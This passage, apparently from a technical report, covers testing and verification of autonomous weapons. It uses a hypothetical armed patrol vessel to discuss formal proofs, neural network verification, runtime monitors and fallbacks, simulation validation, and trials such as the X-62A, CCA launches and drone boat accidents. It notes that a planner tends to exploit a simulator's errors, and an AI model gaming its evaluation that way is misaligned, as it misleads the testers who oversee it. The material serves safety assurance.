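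Without the letter *c*, the vessel could obey the rule by holding the right beliefs about one ship while firing at another. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems*, with a rover that inspects 12 places in a simulated nuclear waste store. Their first version of one rule required the rover to reach a place and eventually perform the action "inspect", but the action didn't name the place, so a rover that skipped the fourth place and inspected the fifth would have passed. They therefore checked a second version, which used the rover's own record of the places it had inspected.

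A vessel that never fires would satisfy the rule, so engineers would need to pair it with one containing ◇. For example, the second rule could state that a vessel which believes all the conditions are met eventually releases a weapon, receives a hold order or stops believing that one of the conditions is met.

A proof of the first rule would cover every order in which the modelled readings could change, which no set of trials can do. It would not show that the vessel's beliefs are true. If the recogniser gives a fishing boat a 99.5% chance of being the permitted warship, the vessel can attack the boat without breaking the rule. Dennis and colleagues deliberately accept this limit because no one can verify the whole real world. They replace "nothing bad ever happens" with "the agent never believes that something bad happens".

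Proving facts about the world takes more assumptions than proving what the robot believes. To prove that the search robot actually finds the person, the researchers had to assume that its sensors detect a person exactly when one is in the same square, that its position estimate is right, and that the person stays still. If the person moves, the proof fails. One strength of the method is that these assumptions appear in the formula, where a reader can challenge them.

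The proofs about the waste-store rover's decisions depend on the rover being at its goal when it reports that it has arrived. The team tested this separately in 47 simulated journeys. The rover stopped 21 centimetres from its goal on average and 43 centimetres away in the worst case. The team had set a tolerance of 25 centimetres and judged that the navigation software met its requirement, although at least one journey would have failed if the tolerance applied to every journey.

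The proof assumes that the patrol vessel's beliefs are correct, which is known to be false at times. It is still useful because, if it holds, any attack on a ship of the wrong class must come from a wrong belief or from a fault outside the verified code. Testers can then concentrate on measuring how often the recogniser is wrong, instead of looking for faulty logic in thousands of patrols.

Some tools can include those error rates in the proof. Izzo, Qu and Veres (2018), in *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning*, describe an agent that software can translate into a probabilistic model. The PRISM checker can then calculate the chance of an event, not just whether it is possible. That is closer to a requirement such as "at most 1 patrol in 1,000", but the accuracy of the result depends on the sensor error rates that engineers supply. The agent can also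 use the model during operation to compare the likely results of its options.

### The Remote Agent deadlock

Testers examined the planner in NASA's Remote Agent with pairwise cases, and the system is also one of the best-documented examples of model checking applied to a real mission. In flight, faults appeared in the software that carried out the plans but not in the planner.

The Executive ran several tasks at once on the spacecraft, and each task had to lock whatever it was going to control so that one could not turn a camera off while another needed it on. In April and May 1997, while the software was still in development, Havelund and colleagues used SPIN to check some of the Executive's core services. They reduced about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model centred on the table of locks. The modelling took about 12 person-weeks and the checking about one week. Each run covered between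 3,000 and 200,000 states and took at most 20 seconds.

They found five errors that the developers acknowledged testing would not have found. One involved a background program that checked the lock table and, if nothing had changed, went to sleep until the next change. If a change came after the check but before the program went to sleep, it missed the change. The patrol vessel has the same kind of gap between checking its target and firing a moment later.

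Remote Agent took control of the spacecraft on 17 May 1999. The next morning it failed to command the engine to stop thrusting. In *Remote Agent Experiment*, Bernard, Gamble and colleagues traced the cause to a missing critical section in the Executive. Two parts of the program were each waiting for a signal from the other, a condition known as deadlock. The error had never occurred on the ground, despite thousands of opportunities.

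The fault had the same form as the 1997 error, but it was in code that programmers had written for a different part of the Executive after the first check ended. Havelund's team had set out to evaluate the technology, not to approve the software, and had no resources to check the rest. The proofs were correct, but they applied to code that did not contain the fault.

After the failure, the model-checking group tried to find the error over a weekend without help from the mission team. Some members read the source code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. Others built a small model from those lines, and SPIN found the deadlock in it. Several people had recognised the pattern from 1997, which suggests that engineers who find one such error should search the whole program for others like it. It also means that the result is not good evidence of how fast the method finds an unfamiliar fault.

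The mission team wrote a correction but decided not to send it to the spacecraft, because they had not tested it enough and thought the deadlock unlikely to recur. In the months before the flight, a review board had rejected 18 of 66 proposed changes, more and more often because there was no time to repeat all the tests. By contrast, a team can rerun formal checks overnight after a change, if the tool reads the code directly or someone updates the model.

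### State explosion

In the satellite results, adding possible faults in three thrusters increased the search from 33 states to 16,609. Researchers call this rapid growth state explosion. Each independent yes-or-no reading doubles the number of combinations the checker may have to consider.

Suppose the patrol vessel's model tracks 20 contacts and classifies each as permitted, not permitted or undecided. Those classifications alone give 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, states. At about 3.5 states per second, the average speed of AJPF's largest satellite run, searching them all would take more than 31 years. At 10,000 states per second, roughly the speed of SPIN's largest runs on Remote Agent's Executive, it would take four days. Ten more contacts would multiply either time by 59,049. The comparison is rough because the machines and programs differed, but SPIN was faster partly because it checked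 a small model that people had spent weeks preparing, whereas AJPF had to execute the agent's actual code.

Engineers can reduce the number of states by abstraction, replacing detailed values with the few distinctions that affect the rule. The vessel's clock, for example, can become "time remains" or "time has run out". If the planner treats every contact by the same logic, engineers may be able to check one contact in full and model the others only as possible interruptions. They then have to justify that simplification, because the planner also compares contacts with each other. Havelund and colleagues admit that they made most of their abstractions informally, without proving that every error in the original would also appear in the simplified model.

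Another option is a mathematical proof that does not list states. Luckcuck and colleagues describe an earlier rover whose planner they could not model-check on any grid larger than 4 × 4. A proof-based method covered grids of every size, but only for an abstract version of the planner. The patrol vessel's sea area needs a grid of more than 16 squares, so its developers would probably face the same choice between an exact check of a small case and a general proof about a simplified planner.

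### Verifying neural networks

The recogniser that supplies the belief "permitted class" is probably a neural network, which has no triggers or guards to read. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, says one key property to check in such networks is whether two inputs that look identical to a person could be classified differently. For the vessel, an engineer might take one photograph of a warship, let the brightness of every pixel vary by up to 1%, and try to prove that the classification never changes.

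Nobody can test all those images, so verification tools calculate with ranges of values. In a toy example, a network has two inputs, *a* and *b*, each between 0.4 and 0.6. Its two neurons compute *h*₁ = max(0, 2*a* − *b*) and *h*₂ = max(0, *a* − *b*). The score is *h*₁ − *h*₂, and a score above 0.1 means "warship".

Over those inputs, *h*₁ lies between 0.2 and 0.8, and *h*₂ between 0 and 0.2. Subtracting the ranges puts the score between 0 and 0.8, which is too wide to settle the classification because the threshold is 0.1. The range is this wide because the calculation lets the two neurons vary independently, although both depend on *a* and *b*. Splitting the problem into two cases solves this. If *a* is at least as large as *b*, the score equals *a*, so it is at least 0.4. If *a* is smaller, *h*₂ is zero and the score is 2*a* − *b*, which is at least 0.2. The score is therefore always above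 the threshold, and the network outputs "warship" for every input in the range.

Each neuron that can be either zero or positive within the range may double the number of cases to check. Twenty such neurons can give about a million cases, and 300 can give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Good tools avoid splitting most neurons into separate cases, because many never switch within a narrow range and rough bounds are often enough. The same network can therefore be easy to verify for tiny changes in brightness but intractable for large ones. A developer who reports that a recogniser "passed formal verification" should state the size of the network, the range of changes, the number of images tried, and the share for which the tool completed a proof.

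Even a complete proof of this kind covers only images close to the chosen photographs. It doesn't cover a ship seen from a new angle, and the network can still mistake a fishing boat for a warship at every brightness. More fundamentally, no one can write a formula for "this image shows a ship of the named class". A small network that sets the rudder from speed, heading and wind is a better candidate for proof, because engineers can state what it must do over the whole range of its few inputs.

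Luckcuck recommends using symbolic methods for high-level decisions and limiting neural networks to narrower jobs, such as interpreting images, within an architecture that contains their failures. This is sensible for a rover that inspects drums, but a lawful attack depends on interpreting the image correctly. In a weapon, the most dangerous error would therefore remain in the component whose properties are hardest to prove.

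### Monitor, switching rule and fallback

Runtime assurance limits the damage from a planner that engineers can't fully verify. A monitor measures how close the vessel is to a limit, and a rule determines when control switches from the planner to a simple fallback, such as stopping. Engineers need to verify only these three parts, so they can use the same protection for a symbolic planner, a learned policy or a language-model agent.

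Suppose the vessel travels at 15 metres per second and needs 20 seconds to react and stop. In that time it can cover at most 15 × 20 = 300 metres, so the monitor orders a stop at least 300 metres inside the boundary. This distance is cautious because the vessel slows as it stops. If it takes 5 seconds to react and then slows steadily to a stop over 15 seconds, it covers 75 + 112.5 = 187.5 metres.

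The designers should keep that reserve and add to it. If the monitor checks the position once a second, the vessel may travel another 15 metres before the next check, and a position error of 20 metres brings the total to 335 metres. In a square 100 nautical miles wide, a strip of that width along the edges takes up less than 1% of the area, so a generous margin leaves almost all of the square available for the mission.

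The switching rule also has to state when the planner gets control back. If the planner gets it back as soon as the vessel is 336 metres from the boundary, and its plan still leads outside, it will turn the vessel round at once and control will pass back and forth. The rule could require the vessel to be a kilometre inside the boundary first, or wait for an operator to return control.

Limits on where and when a weapon may be used are much easier to monitor than limits on target class. A simple device can compare a position with a boundary, read a clock or block a release after a hold order. Checking whether a ship belongs to the permitted class requires a second recogniser, which may be as complex as the weapon's own. A monitor can still refuse a release unless the planner has logged a completed identification with a stated probability of at least 99%. This confirms that the planner followed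 its procedure, but the identification may still be wrong.

Luckcuck and colleagues automatically generate monitors from the written requirements for each part of a robot. The monitors read the messages that the parts exchange and report any violation. The rover's agent stored some information only internally, such as which place it had recorded as reached, so the team had to change the agent to publish that information. Over 30 runs, the monitors barely slowed the rover.

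Those monitors only reported violations. Enforcing a limit adds more delay, because a command has to wait for approval. Whether the delay matters depends on its absolute length compared with how fast the situation can change. The same paper cites another tool whose supervising software lengthened each control cycle by about 957%, but the added delay was only 33.5 microseconds, in which a vessel at 15 metres per second moves half a millimetre.

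Remote Agent had a simple fallback: a single command, from the ground or from the spacecraft's own fault protection, could disable it completely. With that fallback in place, it could endanger the spacecraft only by issuing improper commands or by using up shared resources such as memory and processor time. Bernard and colleagues tested the second risk with a script that deliberately consumed those resources. The patrol vessel's testers should run a similar test, because a monitor on the same computer as the planner may stop working just when the planner goes wrong.

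In the deadlock, Remote Agent failed to give a necessary command, and a monitor that only blocks forbidden commands would have had nothing to block. The vessel therefore also needs a timer that triggers the fallback if the planner issues no command for too long.

### False trips and shared faults

A monitor that trips when nothing is wrong can ruin a mission. A monitor that checks once a second makes 172,800 checks during a 48-hour patrol. If 1 check in 100,000 gives a false alarm, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm per patrol is about 82%.

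Requiring three bad readings in a row would almost eliminate these trips if the errors were independent. But a receiver that gives one bad reading often gives several, so testers should measure how long its errors last as well as how often they occur. Waiting for three readings would also delay a genuine stop by two seconds, so the margin would have to grow by 30 metres. Testers should report false trips per patrol alongside missed trips, since crews who see many false trips may be tempted to widen the limits or switch the monitor off.

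Missed trips are more dangerous, and the usual calculation underestimates how often they happen. Suppose the planner heads for the boundary by mistake on 1 patrol in 100, and the monitor fails to stop it 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, the vessel crosses the boundary on 1 patrol in 10,000. Now suppose the planner and monitor share a satellite receiver, and on 1 patrol in 500 a receiver error takes the vessel over the boundary while both still place it inside. The vessel then crosses on at least 1 patrol in 500, which is 20 times as often, and verifying the monitor's code does not prevent these crossings.

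It would help to give the monitor its own source of position, such as one that combines speed, heading and radar distances to charted landmarks. This source would be less precise and need a wider margin, but it would fail for different reasons than the planner's. When the two sources disagree by more than their known errors, the vessel should treat its position as uncertain and lock its weapons. Testers can check this by feeding a false position to the planner alone, to the monitor alone and to both. The third test shows how much of the vessel's safety depends on a single receiver, and the vessel may well fail it.

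### When stopping is unsafe

Holding fire is usually an acceptable fallback, although the weapon may lose the target. Holding fire doesn't help once a weapon is in flight, so the monitor has to act before release.

Stopping the vessel is less reliable. A stationary vessel in a shipping lane is an obstacle, and a small one may turn side-on to the waves in heavy seas. A vessel that stops 100 metres inside the boundary will also drift across it in less than two minutes if a current of 1 metre per second carries it outwards. The vessel therefore has to hold position under power or turn back towards the middle of the area, and both require a working engine and enough fuel.

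Fallbacks can also conflict. The vessel has a fixed rule to turn away from any ship that comes within 500 metres. If a trawler approaches from the middle of the area while the vessel is near the boundary, the collision rule turns the vessel outwards while the boundary monitor tries to stop it. The designers have to rank the two in advance. One reasonable solution is to treat weapons and movement separately, so that the monitor locks the weapons first and the vessel may then cross the boundary to avoid a collision. This is probably better than hitting the trawler, but it takes an armed vessel into water the commander had excluded, so the commander has to accept that possibility before the patrol.

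## Testing in simulation and on the range

Proofs and monitors do not show how well the whole patrol vessel performs with imperfect sensors in a busy sea. Testers usually find this out in steps, replacing something simulated with something real at each step.

| Step | What it can reveal | What it hides | When to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone in a simulated sea | Bad priorities, broken limits and rare combinations of conditions | Real sensor errors and the speed of the vessel's own computer | The planner meets its requirements in every planned case, and recordings from real sensors support the simulated ones. |
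| The vessel's computer and electronics, fed simulated inputs | Late decisions, full memory, and messages that one device sends and another cannot read | Waves, vibration, salt and glare | Decisions arrive on time under the heaviest expected load, and the emergency stop works. |
| A surrogate vehicle carrying the same software | The effects of real noise, motion and delays | The handling, sensor positions and computing power of the final vessel | The simulator predicts the surrogate's behaviour within a stated error. |
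| The real vessel among virtual ships | Choices in scenes too dangerous or costly to stage | Whether the sensors would have found and identified those ships | The vessel breaks off or asks for input whenever it should. |
| Real targets and inert weapons | The whole chain from detection to release | The damage a weapon would do, and how a determined enemy would react | Results match the predictions that testers wrote down beforehand. |
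| Real weapons | Whether the weapon arms, hits and does the expected damage | How often rare failures happen, because a navy can afford few shots | Officials have what they need to decide on fielding. |

After an unexpected result in a sea trial, the team should return to the simulator to reproduce it and look for similar ones. If the simulator cannot reproduce the result, the simulator has a fault too.

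### Sixteen years of patrols in three hours

The 2,995 clean patrols that would take one vessel 16 years add up to 143,760 hours at sea. Simulating them on 500 machines, each running at 100 times real speed, takes about three hours. A team can therefore repeat the whole set after every software change and include attacks on ferries without hurting anyone. The team also knows the true identity of every simulated ship, so it can count the wrong attacks exactly.

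The Department of Defense warns that some decision software may run properly only in real time, in which case faster simulations are less realistic. In real time, the same 500 machines would need 12 days. If the test includes the vessel's own electronics, every patrol takes the full 48 hours, so ten test benches can complete only 35 patrols a week.

Simulation is faster, but the team has to show that the simulated sea resembles the real one in every respect that affects the planner's decisions. The results depend on models of the radar, the camera, the hull, the weather and the habits of ferry captains. A mistake in one of these models can distort all 2,995 simulated patrols in the same way. The Department of Defense therefore recommends using simulation to complement live testing, not to replace it. It adds that good data for the models are scarce, and that testers may not get the weapon's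 software for their simulator unless the contract provides for it.

*Safe and Effective* (2025), a study by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends that the Pentagon give testers and contractors common, validated simulation tools so that they stop building their own for each project. These could include shared models of the environment, friendly forces and enemies. Sharing would save work and let more people check each model, but any mistake in a model would spread to every project that used it. It therefore seems wise to rerun a sample of cases on a second simulator built by a different team.

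### Checking a simulator against live data

To validate a simulator, testers use it to predict the result of a live trial, run the trial and compare the result with the prediction. Patrols take too long for testers to compare many whole ones, but one patrol in a busy shipping lane provides about 200 contacts, so testers can check individual parts of the simulation well, such as identification distances, turning circles and delays. They still need at least a few whole patrols to check that the parts work together as predicted.

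The Department of Defense wants testers to compare the spread of simulated and real results as well as the average. Suppose the simulated and real vessels both identify warships at 6 miles on average, but the standard deviation is 0.3 miles for the simulated vessel and 1.2 miles for the real one. If the distances follow a normal distribution, the real vessel has to come within 4 miles to identify about 1 warship in 20. This almost never happens in the simulator, so the simulated planner will have made almost no close approaches.

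Testers should also look for patterns in the differences between predicted and actual results. If the simulator is accurate in calm water but overestimates performance by more as the waves grow, its model of the camera or the hull probably omits some effect of motion. Testers can find such patterns by analysing live and simulated results together, with "live or simulated" as one more factor in the experiment. Engineers will then adjust the simulator to fit the live data, so the team needs to set aside some live trials to check the adjusted version.

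Testers can also feed the planner recordings from a real patrol, but this works only until the planner makes a different choice from the one made on the patrol. If the real vessel went north and the planner turns south, the recording has no data on the ships to the south.

A small number of live trials can make a simulator look more accurate than it is. Suppose the simulator predicts that the recogniser will classify 90% of ships correctly in fog, and in live trials the recogniser gets 32 out of 40 right (80%). The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 64% to 91%. A test team could truthfully report that the live data are consistent with the simulator's prediction, but the data are also consistent with an error rate of 36%, more than three times the predicted 10%.

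A better report would give the whole range and the results of rerunning the simulated patrols with the recogniser set to each end of it. It would also separate the conditions in which testers have checked the simulator against live data from those in which they have not. If the roughest live trial took place in moderate seas, the simulator's results for rough seas are extrapolations, however many simulated patrols produced them.

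### How simulated sensors mislead a planner

Simulated sensors often match the error rate of real sensors but not the way real errors occur together. Suppose a fishing boat looks like a warship the weapon is permitted to attack in 10% of camera images, and the planner attacks only after three images in a row match the warship. If the simulator draws each error independently, all three images will be wrong 1 time in 1,000 (0.1³). At sea, the errors might come from a crane on the boat's deck that looks like a mast from one side. Every image from that side will then be wrong, so all three could be wrong up to 1 time in 10. The simulator would make the planner's check look up to 100 times as safe as it is, even though its error rate for single images is correct.

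A planner also tends to exploit a simulator's mistakes, because it searches for the plan with the highest score. If the simulator overstates how well the camera works at dusk, plans that rely on the camera at dusk will score too high and the planner will choose them more often. A learned policy trained in the same simulator can build its whole search method around the mistake. Testers should therefore check the simulator most carefully in the situations the planner seems to choose most often. They can also replace invented noise with sequences of errors recorded from real sensors, which preserve how errors follow one another.

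### Surrogate vehicles and virtual ships

A surrogate is a stand-in vehicle that carries the weapon's software. For aircraft, the Department of Defense describes a progression from simulated physics to small drones, then a converted fighter, and finally the operational aircraft. If testers already know how the surrogate handles, they can more easily attribute odd behaviour to the new software. Losing a cheap surrogate also costs less than losing a prototype.

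The differences matter more for a planner than for an autopilot because they can change its plans. For example, a camera 2 metres above the water on a small workboat has a horizon about 5 kilometres away. On the patrol vessel, the camera might be 10 metres up, with a horizon about 11 kilometres away. The planner on the workboat will detect low objects such as small boats later and have less time to choose, so it may pick different plans than the same software would on the patrol vessel. A small surrogate may also lack room for the computer that the final vessel will carry.

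In a mixed exercise, a real vessel sails on a range while a computer adds simulated ships. The Department of Defense calls this live, virtual and constructive testing. "Live" refers to real people with real equipment, "virtual" to real people operating simulated equipment, and "constructive" to simulated people operating simulated equipment. In one trial, the patrol vessel could meet a constructive ferry, a virtual warship controlled by an officer ashore, and a live support boat.

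How much of the system a trial tests depends on where testers add the virtual ship to the software. If they write it straight into the world model, they bypass the sensors and test only the planner's response to a ship it has already identified. If they add it to the radar signal, they test more of the chain, but the camera will still show empty water where the radar shows a warship. The planner may then treat the target as a radar fault. Testers could turn the camera off, but then they would be testing a vessel with a missing sensor. A trial report should state where testers added each virtual ship.

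### Recording the planner's reasons

In another example, a ferry sails close to a warship that is a permitted target, and the patrol vessel correctly holds fire. The patrol vessel passes if the test judges only the outcome, but cognitive instrumentation, which records the software's beliefs, goals and plans, might show that it held fire for the wrong reason.

| Recorded item | Contents |
|---|---|
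| Beliefs | Contact 7 is a permitted warship (99.4%). Contact 9 is an echo from waves (80%). |
| Goal | Engage contact 7 before it leaves the area. |
| Chosen plan | Track for five more minutes (score 64). |
| Rejected plans | Engage now (score 62), ask an operator (score 41). |

The vessel held fire on contact 9, the ferry, because another five minutes of tracking scored slightly higher than attacking, not because it had detected a danger to people. With a little less fuel or time, it might have attacked. Even if it passed twenty such trials, the results would not be evidence that it protects ferries.

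Testers can also check the logged reason for holding fire by rerunning the trial in the simulator without the ferry. If the vessel still holds fire, the ferry probably played no part in the decision. They can then move the ferry closer, make it larger or give it a clearer echo until the vessel's choice changes. This method works even for a learned policy with no readable plans, although it then shows only which conditions change the choice.

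The Department of Defense recommends standard, government-owned software interfaces with built-in recording points, so that testers can reuse their tools and compare competing products, such as mission software for collaborative combat aircraft. Recording takes processor time, so if the fielded version will run without the recorder, testers need to repeat the timing tests with the recorder off.

### Safety when nobody knows the route

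For an ordinary missile test, range staff can clear the planned path and the area around it where debris could fall. When a weapon plans its own path, staff don't know the path in advance, so they have to clear everywhere the weapon could go before someone stops it.

The size of that area depends mainly on how long it takes to stop the patrol vessel. If the vessel stops within 300 metres, as in the earlier boundary example, staff need to clear about 0.3 square kilometres. If staff take five minutes to notice a problem and stop the vessel, it can travel 4.5 kilometres in any direction at 15 metres per second, and the area grows to about 64 square kilometres.

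The Department of Defense recommends emergency stop buttons, interlocks and runtime assurance. Runtime assurance also lets testers try riskier behaviour. The emergency stop should have its own radio and power supply, and it should trigger if it loses its signal. But testers also have to check that the patrol vessel behaves well without a radio link. They can cut the link that carries orders, so that the planner works alone, and leave the safety link connected so that staff can still stop the vessel.

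Each emergency stop also prevents testers from learning what the vessel would have done next. They can partly find out by starting the simulator from the vessel's recorded state when it was stopped. They should also publish the number of stops, because a hundred trials without an accident are much weaker evidence of safety if staff intervened in thirty of them.

CNAS recommends broader test safety policies, because a failure poses a different risk to human life when the vehicle is uncrewed. This reasoning makes sense over an empty desert, where a crash may cost only money, but it is less convincing when support crews have to work beside the vehicle, as in many trials at sea.

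### The X-62A

The US Air Force's X-62A is a good public example of learned software moving from simulation to flight. It is a modified F-16 that can imitate other aircraft and be flown by software. Teams first tested their software in simulation, then on real hardware with simulated inputs, according to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025). In December 2022, software agents flew the aircraft on 12 test flights against simulated opponents, the Air Force Research Laboratory reported.

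Breaking Defense's *Inside the special F-16 the Air Force is using* describes two safeguards: a specially trained pilot in the back seat could switch the software off at any time, and the aircraft returned automatically to its normal flight controls if the software broke preset limits. Before testing the software in flight, the team checked that the new equipment had not disturbed these controls. The project's manager reported no "major problems" in flight, but did find "some differences compared to simulation-based results".

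In 2023 the X-62A flew mock dogfights against piloted F-16s. The team started with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to head-on encounters within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, wrote that the safety pilots never had to use the switch during the dogfights.

*Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, an Air & Space Forces Magazine article by Josh Wallin, who also wrote the CNAS study, describes problems with the programme's software in flight. The software had easily beaten a human pilot in simulation, but many of the novel behaviours that had excited its developers there led test pilots to switch it off in the air. This is compatible with the official statement if the pilots intervened on earlier flights, since the statement covers only the dogfights. Wallin concludes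 that developers should involve operators much earlier. A simulator with no pilot on board could not have shown that pilots would refuse these manoeuvres, though their refusal doesn't prove that the manoeuvres were bad.

The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights. The flights therefore show that a team can safely test experimental software if it has a pilot and an automatic cut-off. But they are weak evidence of how reliable any one version was, because the software kept changing.

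*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* also notes that the X-62A's software received no data from real-world sensors and faced no uncooperative opponents. The Air Force has since filled part of that gap. Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that in April 2026, agents used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept an airborne target. Kohler does not give the number of attempts or the success rate.

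### Collaborative combat aircraft

The newer combat aircraft fly without a safety pilot. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* describes how testers prepared Anduril's YFQ-44A for its first missile launch in July 2026. They flew it with inert missiles attached to check its handling, then checked in simulation that it carried out an operator's commands precisely. Finally, the aircraft launched a missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026) adds that the missile was inert.

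The Air Force says a human operator makes every decision to release a weapon. A general also said the tests showed that the aircraft can carry out the release sequence autonomously within limits a pilot sets. The launch gave engineers real data for checking their models of the missile and aircraft together, but the sensors had no real target aircraft to detect.

On 6 April 2026, the other design in production, General Atomics' YFQ-42A, crashed shortly after take-off. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* reported that a safety review attributed the crash to an autopilot error in calculating the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company changed the software, and flights resumed after about six weeks.

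General Atomics president David Alexander told Trimble (2026), in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, that the autopilot was new and had made only about 43 flights, compared with nearly 700,000 for the company's standard one. "We found it, we fixed it," he said. Even 43 flights without a crash would have ruled out only crash rates above about 7% per flight, at 95% confidence. The standard autopilot's record didn't help much, because it had flown aircraft that do not manoeuvre hard.

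The autopilot is separate from the mission software, so the crash is not evidence against a planner. But it shows how a simulation could miss a fault. A simulator that took its weight figure from the same calculation would have the same error and might show a normal take-off.

Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the programme, said the response to the crash supported the Air Force's policy of accepting risk in testing instead of in operations. A crash over the desert is better than one in combat, but the argument works only if testing continues until faults become rare, and the Air Force is moving quickly. It aims to have 500 autonomous aircraft in service by 2032, Stassis (2026) reported in *Northrop Grumman's YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight* when a third design flew in October.

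### Drone boats and small drones

A US Navy exercise that went wrong in May 2025 bears directly on the patrol vessel. The Navy was launching 30 drone boats that relied on Anduril's Lattice software when boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. The idle boats became a potential hazard to other vessels, and crews spent the night towing them ashore. More than a dozen boats idled, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. Idling may have been the correct response for one boat, but it was a poor one for so many at once. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, but four sailors raised safety warnings in the follow-up report.

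Two accidents followed that summer. Reuters reported that a support boat was towing a BlackSea vessel when the vessel suddenly accelerated, capsizing the support boat and throwing its captain into the water, from which he was rescued. In July, off California, one drone boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix the software, another struck its side and vaulted over its deck. One was made by BlackSea and the other by its rival Saronic.

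A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents stemmed from software failures and human error, including communication breakdowns between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The towing accident suggests that range staff should physically disconnect the engine before anyone attaches a line.

Reuters' sources said the Pentagon had paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris, which supplied control software for some of the vessels. L3Harris said it stood behind the "safety, integrity and capability" of its product, and the Pentagon described its trials as "competitive and iterative". The Navy, BlackSea and Saronic declined to comment.

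Anduril's aircraft had problems too. One of its interceptor drones crashed in Oregon in August 2025 and started a 22-acre fire, and its Altius drones crashed twice in Air Force tests that November, according to The Daily Upside. According to DroneXL (2025), the company blamed a rotor malfunction for the failure of a Ghost X drone in an Army exercise in Germany and said it had fixed the problem. An Army officer said the drone still needed better power management in extreme cold, a condition that is easy to leave out of a simulation.

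Anduril wrote that "we do fail … a lot", and a spokesperson told Reuters that the incidents were "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests. Chief executive Brian Schimpf told Semafor that such criticism "is what happens when you disrupt an industry". The company has a point that a test programme with no failures is probably too easy, but "hundreds of tests" does not give a failure rate. To work one out, a reader would need the number of trials for each product and software version, the test conditions, and a count of all failures, including those that no journalist reported.

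The Navy reached the last step in the table in July 2026, when operators drove a small uncrewed BlackSea boat carrying a live warhead into the decommissioned assault ship USS Peleliu during an exercise in the Pacific. The boat left a large hole at the ship's waterline, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Tests Out Drone Bomb Boat for the First Time*. The trial tested the boat and its warhead but not a planner, because people had chosen the target and it could not move away or fire back.

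The Navy has since turned to larger craft. It ordered 30 medium uncrewed vessels in September (Trevithick, 2026, *Navy Orders 30 Drone Ships*), and one medium vessel began its first deployment in October (Seck, 2026, *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one deploys*). The trials of small boats are at best surrogate evidence for vessels of that size.

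## Testing for conditions that nobody specified

In February 2007, the computers on six US F-22 fighters crashed as the aircraft crossed the international date line over the Pacific. *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?* (Wood, 2023) quotes a retired general who said the aircraft lost their navigation, their fuel systems and part of their communications. They got home, and engineers soon fixed the code, which apparently could not handle the jump in the date. Simulators and test ranges contain only the conditions that people think to include, and the date line seems to have been overlooked.

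The patrol vessel will also meet conditions that its developers did not specify. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) calls this a certainty for AI models in service. Distribution shift is a mismatch between the conditions in training or testing and those in use. Sometimes it only changes how common familiar things are. If the vessel meets more fishing boats than expected, for example, testers can reweight their earlier results. They can't do this for a condition that never appeared in the tests, because they have no results for it.

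### Five kinds of novelty

| Kind | Example for the patrol vessel | Can testers sample it in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Objects never seen | A floating platform of a new design | Only by imitation, using known objects that developers have not seen |
| Familiar things in a new combination | A ferry towing a damaged warship at night | Largely, once somebody has listed the parts |
| An adversary who adapts | An enemy who changes behaviour after watching the vessel | Today's ideas, but not the enemy's response to the fielded vessel |
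| Other autonomous systems | Another navy's uncrewed vessel in the same water | Only systems that testers can borrow or model |
| A mission that changes after design | A move from open sea to a crowded strait | Changes that planners can already foresee |

The date line belongs in the second row. It is on every map, and combinatorial testing could have included it as one more setting.

Missions often change in war. The Department of Defense gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings. Aircrews later worked out how to use it against moving vehicles. An autonomous weapon has no crew on board to make such adjustments, so testers have to show that the new use works before a commander relies on it.

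### Withheld conditions and random scenes

An independent test team can simulate unfamiliar conditions by withholding some of the available data from the developers. Suppose there are images and recordings of 60 types of ship. Before training starts, the team picks ten types and withholds all the images and recordings of them. When the autonomous vessel is finished, the team presents it with those ten types and checks that it responds as the requirements demand when it is unsure, by continuing to track the ship, asking an operator or leaving.

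The team has to withhold whole types of ship, harbours or seasons from training, because photographs set aside at random would resemble those that remain.

Each withheld type counts as roughly one trial, however many pictures of it the team has. If the system handles all ten types correctly, the earlier formula for clean patrols gives 95% confidence only that it fails on no more than about 26% of unfamiliar types. This assumes the ten resemble the unfamiliar types the vessel will meet. Developers will also train on any type they learn about, and it can then no longer serve as an unfamiliar one, so the team needs to keep other types in reserve.

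Random variation of simulated scenes takes less preparation. Testers list the features that can vary, set a range for each, and let software draw values thousands of times. These features include the surroundings, such as light, weather and the positions of other ships, and the state of the vessel, such as sensor noise or a rudder that no longer turns fully. Unlike a covering array, which uses only chosen settings, this method also tries values between them.

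If the ranges are too narrow, they leave out conditions that matter, and if they are too wide, they fill the sample with scenes that could never happen. Rare faults also take many runs to find. By the same formula, a fault that appears in 1 in 10,000 random scenes takes about 30,000 scenes to find.

### Searching for the likeliest path to failure

Most randomly generated test scenes end without a failure. Adaptive stress testing uses the results of earlier runs to steer later ones towards failure, with the aim of finding the most likely failure. Likelihood matters because almost any system fails if its surroundings are hostile enough. For example, an oncoming car can always swerve at the last moment, when no driver could avoid it.

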